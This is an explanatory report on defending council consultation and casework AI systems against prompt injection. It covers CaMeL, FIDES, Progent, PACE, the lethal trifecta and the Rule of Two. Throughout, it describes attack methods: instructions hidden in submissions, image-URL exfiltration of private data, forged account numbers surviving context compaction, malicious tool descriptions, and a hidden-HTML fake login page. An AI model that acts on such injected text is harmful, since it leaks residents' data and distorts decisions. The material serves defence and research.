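An attack's chance of success depends on the number of attempts almost as much as on the model, and it also depends on the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts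 succeeded without additional safeguards. With those safeguards, an attack still succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases.

A single respondent may get only one real attempt, but a consultation has many respondents. Suppose 50 supporters of the closure each submit a different injection, and each has the 0.2% chance of success that Anthropic measured for Opus 5. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. That is far lower than with an older model, but it isn't negligible for a system that may run hundreds of consultations.

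The tests also measured something different from what a council needs to know. They checked whether an attack could make an agent steal or destroy data, take over a system or move money without permission. A model could refuse all of these actions and still repeat an invented survey in a summary. The municipal study found that its most resistant model had no special protection against this kind of manipulation, and that its most persistent failures involved false values that did not look like commands.

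Even so, there is a strong case for using these defences. A filter costs little to run and needs no change to the main model. A department that replaces an old model with a resistant new one benefits at once. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, and most of the real attempts found so far have been unsophisticated, including the blunt commands that Elliott and the Brazilian lawyers hid in court filings. A council that stops such attempts has fewer bad summaries to find later. David C advises distrusting any product that claims to stop prompt injection and preferring suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces the risk.

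### When a filter silences an honest citizen

A public body that discards a flagged submission may leave someone out of a decision that affects them, whereas a company that blocks a harmless email usually loses only some convenience. The public body may also have a legal duty to consider the submission. The person who sent it is unlikely to find out that it was discarded, because they saw a thank-you message on the website and a report on 1,000 responses doesn't show that one is missing.

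Some honest submissions will look like attacks. A security researcher answering a consultation on AI might quote an injection to explain the danger. A parent might quote the words pupils used to trick the software that marks their homework. Someone who made a mistake might write, "Please ignore my previous response and use this one instead". The first two are useful evidence about the risk the filter exists to reduce, and the third is an ordinary request to the council.

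The municipal study found no loss of accuracy on honest files under its guardrail. But it gives no separate result for honest files that quote or discuss instructions, and housing allowance applications seldom do either. A department would have to add such examples to its own tests. It could write a few dozen, run them through the filter with ordinary responses, and check which ones it removes.

Discarding the whole document does the most damage. In the retraining experiment that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged, including information the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks, even though the filter blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own defence. A consultation could likewise lose a resident's account of a dangerous crossing because of one odd sentence at the end.

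An opponent of a campaign could use such a filter to suppress its supporters' responses. Campaign groups often give supporters a template to copy, and the opponent could circulate a version containing a phrase that the filter blocks. Hundreds of people might paste it in without noticing, and the filter would remove their responses, giving one person the kind of excessive influence it was meant to prevent.

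A public body can avoid most of this harm by having the filter flag submissions instead of deleting them. An official then reads each flagged submission in the original and adds its points to the analysis by hand. In the national consultation described earlier, the better filter would flag about 133 of 100,000 responses, which one person could probably read in a day or two. A department could also tell respondents that a person will read any response the software can't process safely, so that nobody has to avoid a subject to be heard.

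When the official finds a real attack, they should still record the opinion that came with it. The high-street resident supports the closure and is entitled to say so once. The flags are also worth keeping because, as David C points out, attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a log of failed attempts can give early warning. Several near-identical responses with slightly different instructions would suggest that someone is experimenting, and that some versions may already have passed the filter.

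## Keeping submitted text apart from instructions

A council can also accept that an injection will sometimes succeed, and build the system so that a successful injection can do little harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

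### Two models instead of one

Suppose an officer asks a casework assistant to summarise a resident's letter and email the summary to the transport team. If the assistant uses a single model, that model reads the letter and the officer's request in the same prompt, and it can also send email. A line in the letter could make the model send the summary, or someone else's case file, to an outside address.

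In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting this work between two models. A privileged model receives the officer's request, plans the steps and can use tools, but never reads the letter. A quarantined model reads the letter but has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. When the quarantined model returns a summary, the orchestrator stores it under a name such as $SUMMARY and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then issues an instruction to email $SUMMARY to the transport team, and the orchestrator inserts the text as it sends the message.

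No sentence from the letter reaches the privileged model, so the letter can't add a recipient or a second email. It can still change the summary, and the transport team will receive whatever the quarantined model wrote.

The separation also fails if an officer pastes text from a letter into the request, because the system then treats that text as the officer's own words. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that someone might trick a user into pasting untrusted text this way. An officer could easily do it by copying a paragraph into the chat box to ask what it means. A council can reduce the risk by having officers refer to letters by case number, so that the software always fetches them as untrusted text.

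### Patterns for reading documents

Willison's design is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Two of the others, action-selector and context minimisation, mainly suit chatbots. In the first, the model only picks from a list of preset actions and never reads their results. In the second, the software deletes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer. The remaining three patterns are more useful for submissions.

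In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails someone's calendar to their boss. An injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the body of the email but cannot add a tool call or change the recipient.

In map-reduce, the software processes each document in a separate model call that has no access to harmful tools, then combines the results. For example, an agent might have to find the invoices in a folder and send them to the accounts department. A separate call reads each file and returns only yes or no. An attacker can write a file that gets wrongly marked as an invoice, but they could get the same result by sending an actual invoice.

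Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow two ways of combining the results. Ordinary code can combine them using an operation that tampering with a single input can't distort much. Another model can also combine them if software first checks that the results can't contain an instruction, for example by accepting only numbers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list map-reduce and the two-model pattern as suitable for screening CVs, which is much like choosing residents for a hearing.

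The 2025 version of Consult met neither condition when it merged topics, because one model call read free-text lists written by another. Processing each response in a separate call would have kept an injection out of the prompts containing other people's responses, but it could still have reached the merge through those lists.

The last pattern, code-then-execute, replaces the list of tool calls with a program that a model writes.

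### CaMeL: labels that follow the data

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its privileged model writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the letter. For the officer's request, the program might look like this:

```
letter = read_letter(case_number)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this letter", letter)
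send_email(to=transport_team, body=summary)
```

A program called an interpreter runs these lines. It gives each value a provenance label, which records its source, and a list of who may read it. The label follows the data, so a summary of the letter carries the letter's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

This check matters when the assistant uses a submission for more than a summary. Suppose the officer asks it to send the case notes to the address in the letter. In the two-model pattern, the quarantined model would extract an address and the privileged model would pass it on by variable name, so an attacker could use an injection to have the notes sent anywhere. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the letter, and the council's policy can forbid sending case notes to an address from that source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025)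 argues that checks based on the origin of data hold up better against unfamiliar attacks than checks for suspicious strings.

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

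Tracking labels correctly is difficult. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports several gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter can label the result as trusted. The interpreter also updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. Suppose a program marks a case as urgent, then changes the mark to routine if the letter mentions no danger. When the letter mentions danger, the program skips the change, so the mark keeps its trusted label even though it depends on the letter.

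*Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to Python's flexibility, which makes programs hard to analyse before they run, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

A planner that has to write the whole program in advance can't see any results while it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner work one step at a time and read trusted results as they arrive. FIDES uses information-flow control, which means labelling data and enforcing rules about where data with each label may go.

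FIDES gives data one label for integrity and another for confidentiality. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both kinds is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text that combines them.

FIDES checks the labels before a tool runs. A strict policy allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and all its details are trusted. A looser policy might require an email's recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body, as the officer's request would require.

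If the planner read an untrusted letter, everything it decided afterwards would be untrusted too, and these checks would block most of its tools. FIDES therefore stores untrusted values under variable names, as in Willison's pattern, but leaves trusted values visible to the planner. For example, the planner might see when a letter arrived and which case it belongs to, but not its text.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

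| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases they did not consider real successes. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding untrusted values made the agent more useful under those checks. FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's on average, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Even with o1, FIDES used the hidden variables less reliably than a person would.

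### A model that can give only three answers

The planner sometimes requires information about a hidden submission. FIDES lets it query a quarantined model whose output is limited to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A consultation can use a quarantined model with the same limit on its output, without a planner.

Suppose the council wants to record each resident's position on the high street closure. Ordinary code puts one response into a prompt with a fixed question, and the quarantined model must return "for", "against" or "unclear". The software can enforce this through constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that continue one of the allowed answers. The code then adds each "for" or "against" to the matching total and puts "unclear" responses in a queue for an officer.

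A choice between *n* answers carries at most log₂(*n*) bits of information, which is about 1.58 bits for three answers. The resident's instruction to report that most people agree cannot fit into that, however the resident phrases it. Even if it did fit, code that only compares the answer with three fixed words couldn't follow it.

The label can still be wrong. An injection might cause an objection to be recorded as support, or the model might misread an honest response. In this count, each wrong label changes only one vote, and anyone who wants to be recorded as a supporter can write in support. If the label decided whether someone received a grant, a single bit would be enough to cause real harm. The limit on information restricts what an attacker can communicate to the rest of the system, but it doesn't measure what the attacker can gain.

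A few design details can undo the protection:

- **Explanations.** Consult's mapping step returned a reason with each set of topics. A reason is free text, so it can contain an instruction. Officials can read it, but the software should not pass it to another model.
- **The list of answers.** Garby and colleagues require the list to be fixed in advance. In theme mapping, officials who review the model's theme names are therefore also deciding whether that text is safe to use in later prompts.
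- **Errors.** A failed call is a fourth possible result, which raises the limit to two bits. A worse problem arises if the software copies part of the response into an error message and includes this in the next prompt, because that lets free text through again.

The information that labels can carry also adds up across responses. Marking one response yes or no on twenty themes conveys at most 20 bits, less than three typed characters. A thousand responses, each given one of three labels, can carry nearly 1,600 bits, enough for a long sentence. An organised group could in theory spell out an instruction through the order of its labels, but code that only counts the labels ignores their order.

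Restricting the form of an answer does less against content substitution. If the software accepts only a number for an applicant's income, an attacker can't insert a command there but can still supply a false figure. In the Spanish municipal study, false values in attachments were among the attacks that survived every defence. Provenance labels could help if the council required the income figure to come from the official form and had code copy it from the relevant field. Having a model read both the form and the attachments wouldn't work, because its answer would carry both labels and the code couldn't tell which document the figure came from. The copied figure would still be false if the applicant lied on the form.

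### What a noninterference theorem proves

A noninterference theorem shows that changing certain inputs cannot affect certain outputs. Garby and colleagues prove one for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which a program can prompt a model, start a separate conversation with it and run code the model writes. Every value has a label, and every step passes the labels on.

For a reading agent, the theorem means that replacing all the submissions does not change the probabilities for any result without an untrusted label, as long as the program and its trusted inputs, such as the officer's request, stay the same. The only exception is differences due to runs that never finish. The theorem compares probabilities because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

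Because of the exception for unfinished runs, a submission might stop the program, for instance by causing a label check to fail. The theorem limits how much else this can change. It bounds the distance between the probabilities of the trusted results under two sets of submissions, where a distance of 0 means the probabilities are identical. The distance is at most the average of the two sets' shares of unfinished runs. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one set and 4% with the other, the distance is at most 0.03. If every run finishes, the probabilities are identical.

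These defences don't require the model to resist an injection, but they do require developers to label every submission as untrusted and check the labels wherever a value could trigger an action. This is easy to get wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a public body should make untrusted the default.

The theorem also treats every data source as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge simplifies how real tools work. They checked the proof and the interpreter in Lean, a system for verifying mathematics by computer, but the proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network.

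Costa and colleagues gave FIDES a weaker guarantee than full noninterference, which they thought would rule out too many tool calls. FIDES controls the direct movement of secret data, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still be able to infer something about that data.

Real tasks sometimes require an agent to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has a command called endorsement that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. When a program uses it, the theorem still guarantees that secrets don't reach public outputs, but it no longer guarantees that the endorsed text can't influence trusted results.

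Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran each pair of task and attack three times on each of three models, and the attack succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop it.

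With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same tasks, it completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. This is much lower than CaMeL's overall figure of 77%, but it covers only banking and uses a different model. With so few tasks, the margins of error are 19 to 27 percentage points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The attacks didn't adapt to either system.

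Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a bill and pay it, and the attacker had replaced the bill with a false one. When the researchers removed endorsement, the agent no longer paid the false bill, but it also could not pay genuine bills from a file. A council that pays grants into whatever account an applicant's letter names would face the same problem. The label shows that the account number came from the letter, but not whether it belongs to the applicant.

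### Why the guarantee cannot cover a summary

If the high street summary had to satisfy noninterference, it could not depend on what residents wrote. A consultation with 620 opponents and one with 620 supporters would have to produce the same summary, or the same possible summaries with the same probabilities. A useful summary has to depend on the submissions, so it must be labelled untrusted, and no noninterference theorem can guarantee that its content is right.

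The council can prevent a submission from influencing much of what surrounds the summary, including which files the agent opens, which queries the software runs on other responses, and who receives the report. These guarantees matter more for a casework assistant that can send email and search internal documents than for Consult, which has no tools.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge the limit in their example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the result to a colleague. Their design stops the emails from choosing the recipient, but one of them could still tell the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The cases they excluded from their count of successful attacks include those that changed only text, without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. This is reasonable in a test of whether an agent can keep control of its tools. But a resident who gets the agent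 to report false support for the closure in its summary has carried out this kind of attack, so a score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is no evidence that the summary would be safe.

Labels also become less informative as the software combines submissions. If a model summarises 50 responses in one prompt, a cautious system has to treat every sentence of the summary as possibly influenced by all 50. Costa and colleagues mention a possible refinement by Siddiqui and others, which looks for a smaller set of inputs that produces a similar answer and regenerates the answer from that set alone. This would narrow the list of sources, but a summary based on one false response could still be false.

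The label should stay with the summary after the model has written it. A model that drafts a rule from summarised arguments, as in the design for SweetREX, is still working with text that commenters influenced, even if it never reads the comments themselves. If the software treats the summaries as trusted, an instruction that survived summarisation can reach a model with more power.

### When an agent condenses its own history

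Labels can also disappear during a long session, such as an officer's afternoon of work on a thick case file. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent nearing the limit may have a model summarise the earlier conversation and then continue from the summary. Developers call this context compaction.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each time, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as though the user had written it. Text from documents the agent had read could therefore enter the summary and appear to come from the user.

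Compaction, which replaces an agent's conversation history with a summary, can undermine permission systems that use the user's request to decide what the agent may do. In one test, the user had given the account for a rent payment, but a notice planted by an attacker listed a different account as ordinary information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When the system set permissions from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model setting the permissions and 59% with another. It never did so when it used the user's original words. The permission system worked as designed each time, but the summary had given it the wrong text as the user's request.

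Fei and colleagues had configured the system to set new permissions for every request, whereas its developers' versions set them once per session. Setting them once per session would have avoided this failure, but the agent then completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when permissions were set for every request.

A better summariser would not solve the problem. The models often marked commands as suspicious, but they rarely marked a false account number, because it looked like any other. Fei and colleagues prove a general limit for systems that see only text, without a record of who wrote it. Let *p*(genuine) be the chance that such a system accepts a detail from a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then:

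*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *D*

*D* is the total variation distance between texts that contain genuine records and texts that contain forgeries. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker can reduce *D* to 0 by copying the usual format and choosing a typical value. The system will then accept forgeries as often as genuine records.

One defence gives the agent and the permission system different texts. The agent still works from a summary of the session, while the permission system receives the user's own messages. The software marks these messages with a cryptographic code when they arrive and copies them unchanged each time the session is summarised. The permission system also checks that the messages are complete and in order, so an attacker can't replay an old request or drop a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions. In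 40 attacked test sessions, no action by an attacker succeeded.

This restores the distinction between the officer's instructions and the documents' text, but it cannot show that a document is genuine. If the officer tells the assistant to pay the account named in an applicant's letter, the account number may be false even though the instruction is authentic.

If FIDES's labels covered the summarising step in compaction, the summary would be marked untrusted whenever any of its source material was untrusted. The checks would then block many of the agent's later actions. The officer would notice that the agent had stopped working, which is inconvenient but safer than having it act on an attacker's text.

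### What a fixed plan costs

A letter about parking permits might mention at the end that the writer has a newborn baby and no heating. A caseworker would probably contact the housing team, but an agent whose plan is to classify the letter and draft a reply about parking would not, because nobody included that step and the planner can't add it without reading the letter.

Restricted answers can restore some of this flexibility. Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that uses a quarantined model to check whether an email requests a meeting, and creates a calendar entry only if the answer is yes. A council could likewise check whether a letter suggests that someone is in danger. This works for situations the designers anticipated, and an option such as "something else" can send letters about anything else to a person.

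How much this separation limits an agent also depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks and found that only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with over 40% in banking and messaging. Consultation analysis repeats the same steps for every response, so staff can write the plan themselves instead of using a planning model. Casework is more varied, and agents doing it are the most likely to have tools worth attacking.

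Better models help to some extent, as the results with o1 suggest, but the rules themselves also prevent some tasks from being completed. Garby and colleagues cite another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its policies and only 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks needed data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow. Endorsement lets the agent complete some of these tasks by having someone decide in advance which untrusted data it may act on, but this gives up part of the security guarantee.

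Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building narrower agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. For a public body, much of the drawback is extra staff time. If one letter in 20 is classified as "something else", a council that receives 200 letters a week needs someone to read ten of them. An attacker could also get a letter classified this way, but the only effect would be that a member of staff reads it.

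## Restricting tools, permissions and outputs

A council can also limit what an agent can do, so that an attacker who takes control of it through an injection gains very little. The first step is to list what the job requires. To label one response about the high street, a model needs the response, the question and a way to return a label, but not a search engine, an email account or anyone else's response.

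Casework assistants are harder to restrict because they have to look things up to draft replies. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system has only the access its current task requires. An officer's login would give the assistant too much access, because it opens every case the officer might ever handle. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

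### Five permissions

The table lists five permissions that a casework assistant might have, the worst an injection in a letter could do with each, and a restriction that prevents it.

| Permission | Worst an injected letter could do | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read other case files | Put another resident's medical or financial details into a reply | The software opens only the case on the officer's screen, and the model can't supply a case number |
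| Search the web | Send private details to an outside site inside a search term or web address | No web access, only a search of the council's own stored guidance |
| Send email | Send the case file to a stranger, or make a promise in the council's name | The agent saves a draft, and only the officer's account can send it |
| Change a case record | Mark requirements as met, close someone's case or replace their bank details | The agent writes to a separate "suggestions" field and has no write access to the record |
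| Write to long-term memory | Leave an instruction that affects every later case | The software erases the agent's notes after each case, and only staff can edit its standing settings |

These restrictions must be built into the software and the account settings. A prompt instruction not to open other files works only if the model follows it, whereas an account without access to those files can't open them, whatever a submission contains.

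Some assistants save notes between sessions, such as how an officer likes letters to begin. This memory is easy to overlook as a risk because it looks like a convenience. If an injection gets into the notes, it can distort how the assistant handles other people's letters, and anyone who investigates those cases will find nothing wrong with the letters themselves.

Least privilege is awkward to apply to an agent that does many kinds of work. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a policy broad enough for every task lets attacks through, while a policy written for one task is too narrow for the others. An agent needs to send email when asked to "email Alice an update", but during "summarise my unread emails" the same permission gives an attacker a way to get data out. The problem is easier for a council than for the designer of a personal assistant, because most of a council's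 tasks repeat. It can run one agent that summarises and another that drafts, each with its own short list of permissions.

### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions that do little damage alone are dangerous in combination. An injection that makes an agent open a private file gains the attacker nothing unless the contents reach them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

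An agent that reads submissions has to process untrusted content, so the council has to remove either its access to private data or its ability to communicate externally. Willison counts any web request as external communication, including one that loads an image, as well as any link that a user might click. For example, an injection could make an assistant's reply include an image whose web address ends with the applicant's date of birth. The officer's browser would request the image, and the attacker's server would record the address. The officer might see only a broken picture.

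Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. He says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. But a vendor can't protect customers who connect extra tools themselves, so an officer who links an approved assistant to a new search tool might recombine all three capabilities.

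The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injection that closes a family's housing case steals nothing and may do more harm.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that kind of harm as well. It advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
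- It can change state (alter stored data, for example) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work on its own, and a person or some other reliable check should at least supervise it.

Reading agents always have the first property. A consultation summariser may also have the second, because responses can contain names and addresses, but it complies with the rule if it can only return text to officials. A casework assistant that can edit the case record has all three.

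An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent uses the internet first, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A casework assistant could look up public guidance this way before the software gives it the applicant's file.

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". In an update to his November post *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) objected that an agent that can read untrusted text and change state could do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

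Ayzenberg answers the objection, but someone still has to decide which systems matter. An engineer might not consider the order of a queue sensitive, though a family in emergency accommodation would.

The rule applies to one session at a time, and Meta treats a new session with an empty context window as a fresh start. If the agent saved notes from a letter containing an injection, those notes can carry the injection into the new session, so a council should count them as untrustworthy input too.

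### Progent: checking every tool call

These rules help a designer choose permissions. Progent enforces them while the agent works. It sits between the agent and its tools and compares every call, including the details the model has filled in, with a list of rules. In simplified form, the rules for answering one letter might be:

```
allow read_case(case = 4471)
allow save_draft(case = 4471, text = anything)
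```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. If an injection makes the model request case 4472 or try to send an email, the call fails and the agent receives an error message.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. The model also reads the tool results, so an injection in them could influence the changes it proposes. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not.

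If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval, so between approvals the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow, whatever an injection makes the model propose. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It doesn't guarantee that the initial rules were right or that an approver will refuse a bad request.

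Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every proposed policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

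Most attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. A council that controls its own list of tools can avoid this more easily than someone who installs tools from the internet.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for protecting only tool calls and for depending on policies that are easy to get wrong. It also warns that an injection in a tool result might cause a policy update to loosen the rules. The approval step prevents this if officers check each update properly, but an officer who routinely approves updates without checking them would provide little more protection than the automatic setting.

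### A test with an attacker who adapts

Narisetty and colleagues reviewed Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and several similar systems, which they call out-of-band defences because they enforce security outside the model. They warn that researchers have tested these systems mainly on fixed lists of attacks, the same method that once made filters and specially trained models look strong. They therefore tested Progent against an adaptive attack.

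The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also generated Progent's policies. Narisetty and colleagues took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo categories (banking, messaging and office work), paired each task with every attack in its category, and ran every combination three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to get the model writing the policies to add it to the allowed list.

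Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. Adaptive attacks against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Their lower success rate may be because the polite wording meant to fool the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions.

Progent therefore held in this test, but the result is encouraging only to a limited extent because Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written attack on one weak model. They did not use automated optimisation or try an attack that needs only the tools the policy already allows. They describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and their company builds agent-security tools based on the same approach. They compared CaMeL, FIDES and the others using published descriptions, without testing them.

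With Progent, the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues saw no such drop in task completion with GPT-4o, so a stronger model might write better policies.

In the office category, no attack succeeded, even without a defence. In a typical case that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the model read an injection in a calendar entry and carried on answering the user's question. The injection was an instruction to forward a security code and delete an email. The test didn't measure whether an injection could change the answer itself, so the result offers limited reassurance about software that only reads.

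### PACE: checking where a call came from

Progent checks what a call contains but not where its contents came from. A newer system, PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement), checks both immediately before the tool runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, argue that vetting a tool before installing it can't replace this check. They describe two email tools that a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell apart, because the code is identical and only the written descriptions differ. One description instructs the model to use a fixed template, and the other instructs it to copy a password into the message.

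When the agent proposes a call, PACE freezes the details so that they can't change during the check. It then does two things:

1. **It traces influence.** PACE keeps a graph of which data has flowed where. If untrusted text or protected data could reach a harmful action through the proposed call, it looks for the cheapest way to break the connection, which may mean blocking the call.
2. **It checks authority.** PACE lists the call's effects and compares them with what the user's own request authorised, including the action, its target, its details, any budget and an expiry time. Text that the model writes can't create or extend this authority.

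If an officer asks the assistant to email a summary to the transport team, the request authorises only that email. If an injection prompts the assistant to send a second email, that email fails the authority check, however the attacker phrased the injection.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models from 2026. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. The table shows its AgentDojo results as percentages, with attack figures for whichever group of attacks worked best on each model.

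| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, PACE | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, PACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8 | 5.1 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0 | 8.1 | 73.8 | 72.1 |

PACE did less well elsewhere. On one set of attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, 30.8% still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna.

Li and colleagues also ran other defences on the same models. On the PASB benchmark, the strongest attacks succeeded 85% to 97.5% of the time without a defence, and still succeeded 62.5% to 80% of the time with Progent. CaMeL had blocked every attack within its threat model in earlier AgentDojo tests, but up to 36% of attacks succeeded against it in these tests. A rival team may not have set up either system as its developers would have, but a department shouldn't assume that a near-zero result on one benchmark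 will hold on another.

In an adaptive test, a search program had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 attacks that required an action the user had not authorised. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases and one model, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

Most of PACE's benefit seems to come from the authority check. In a separate comparison of PACE's parts on Qwen, that check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack in the sample, and the agent completed 64.6% of its tasks, compared with 76.8% without a defence. Tracing influence alone also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks because PACE blocked so much. For a public body with a few standard tasks, checking each call against the officer's request may therefore provide much of the benefit without the more complicated tracing.

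PACE's mathematical guarantees cover only the data flows and effects that developers have described to the system. Its search for protected data recognises several encodings but misses paraphrase and translation, so "the applicant has a heart condition" might get out if reworded. The version that Li and colleagues tested is also more permissive than the one their main proofs cover, because when the authority check accepts a call, it can allow that call even if the influence check would block it.

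### When the output becomes a channel

Both systems check tool calls, but the software that displays an agent's answer can also carry out an attacker's instructions. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes one such attack, in which a hidden witness quotation produced a fake login page in Vincent, vLex's legal assistant.

The quotation included HTML, the code that tells a browser how to build a web page. When Vincent listed the document's quotations, it copied the HTML too. The user's browser treated the HTML as part of Vincent's page, fetched the attacker's website, and displayed it over the chat, so a password typed there went to the attacker.

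The user wanted quotations, and Vincent copied the hidden text, which looked like one. The text didn't need to contain a command, so a filter that searches for commands might have found nothing, and a model trained to ignore injected instructions could still have copied it. Taking away Vincent's email or search tools wouldn't have helped either, because the browser fetched the page.

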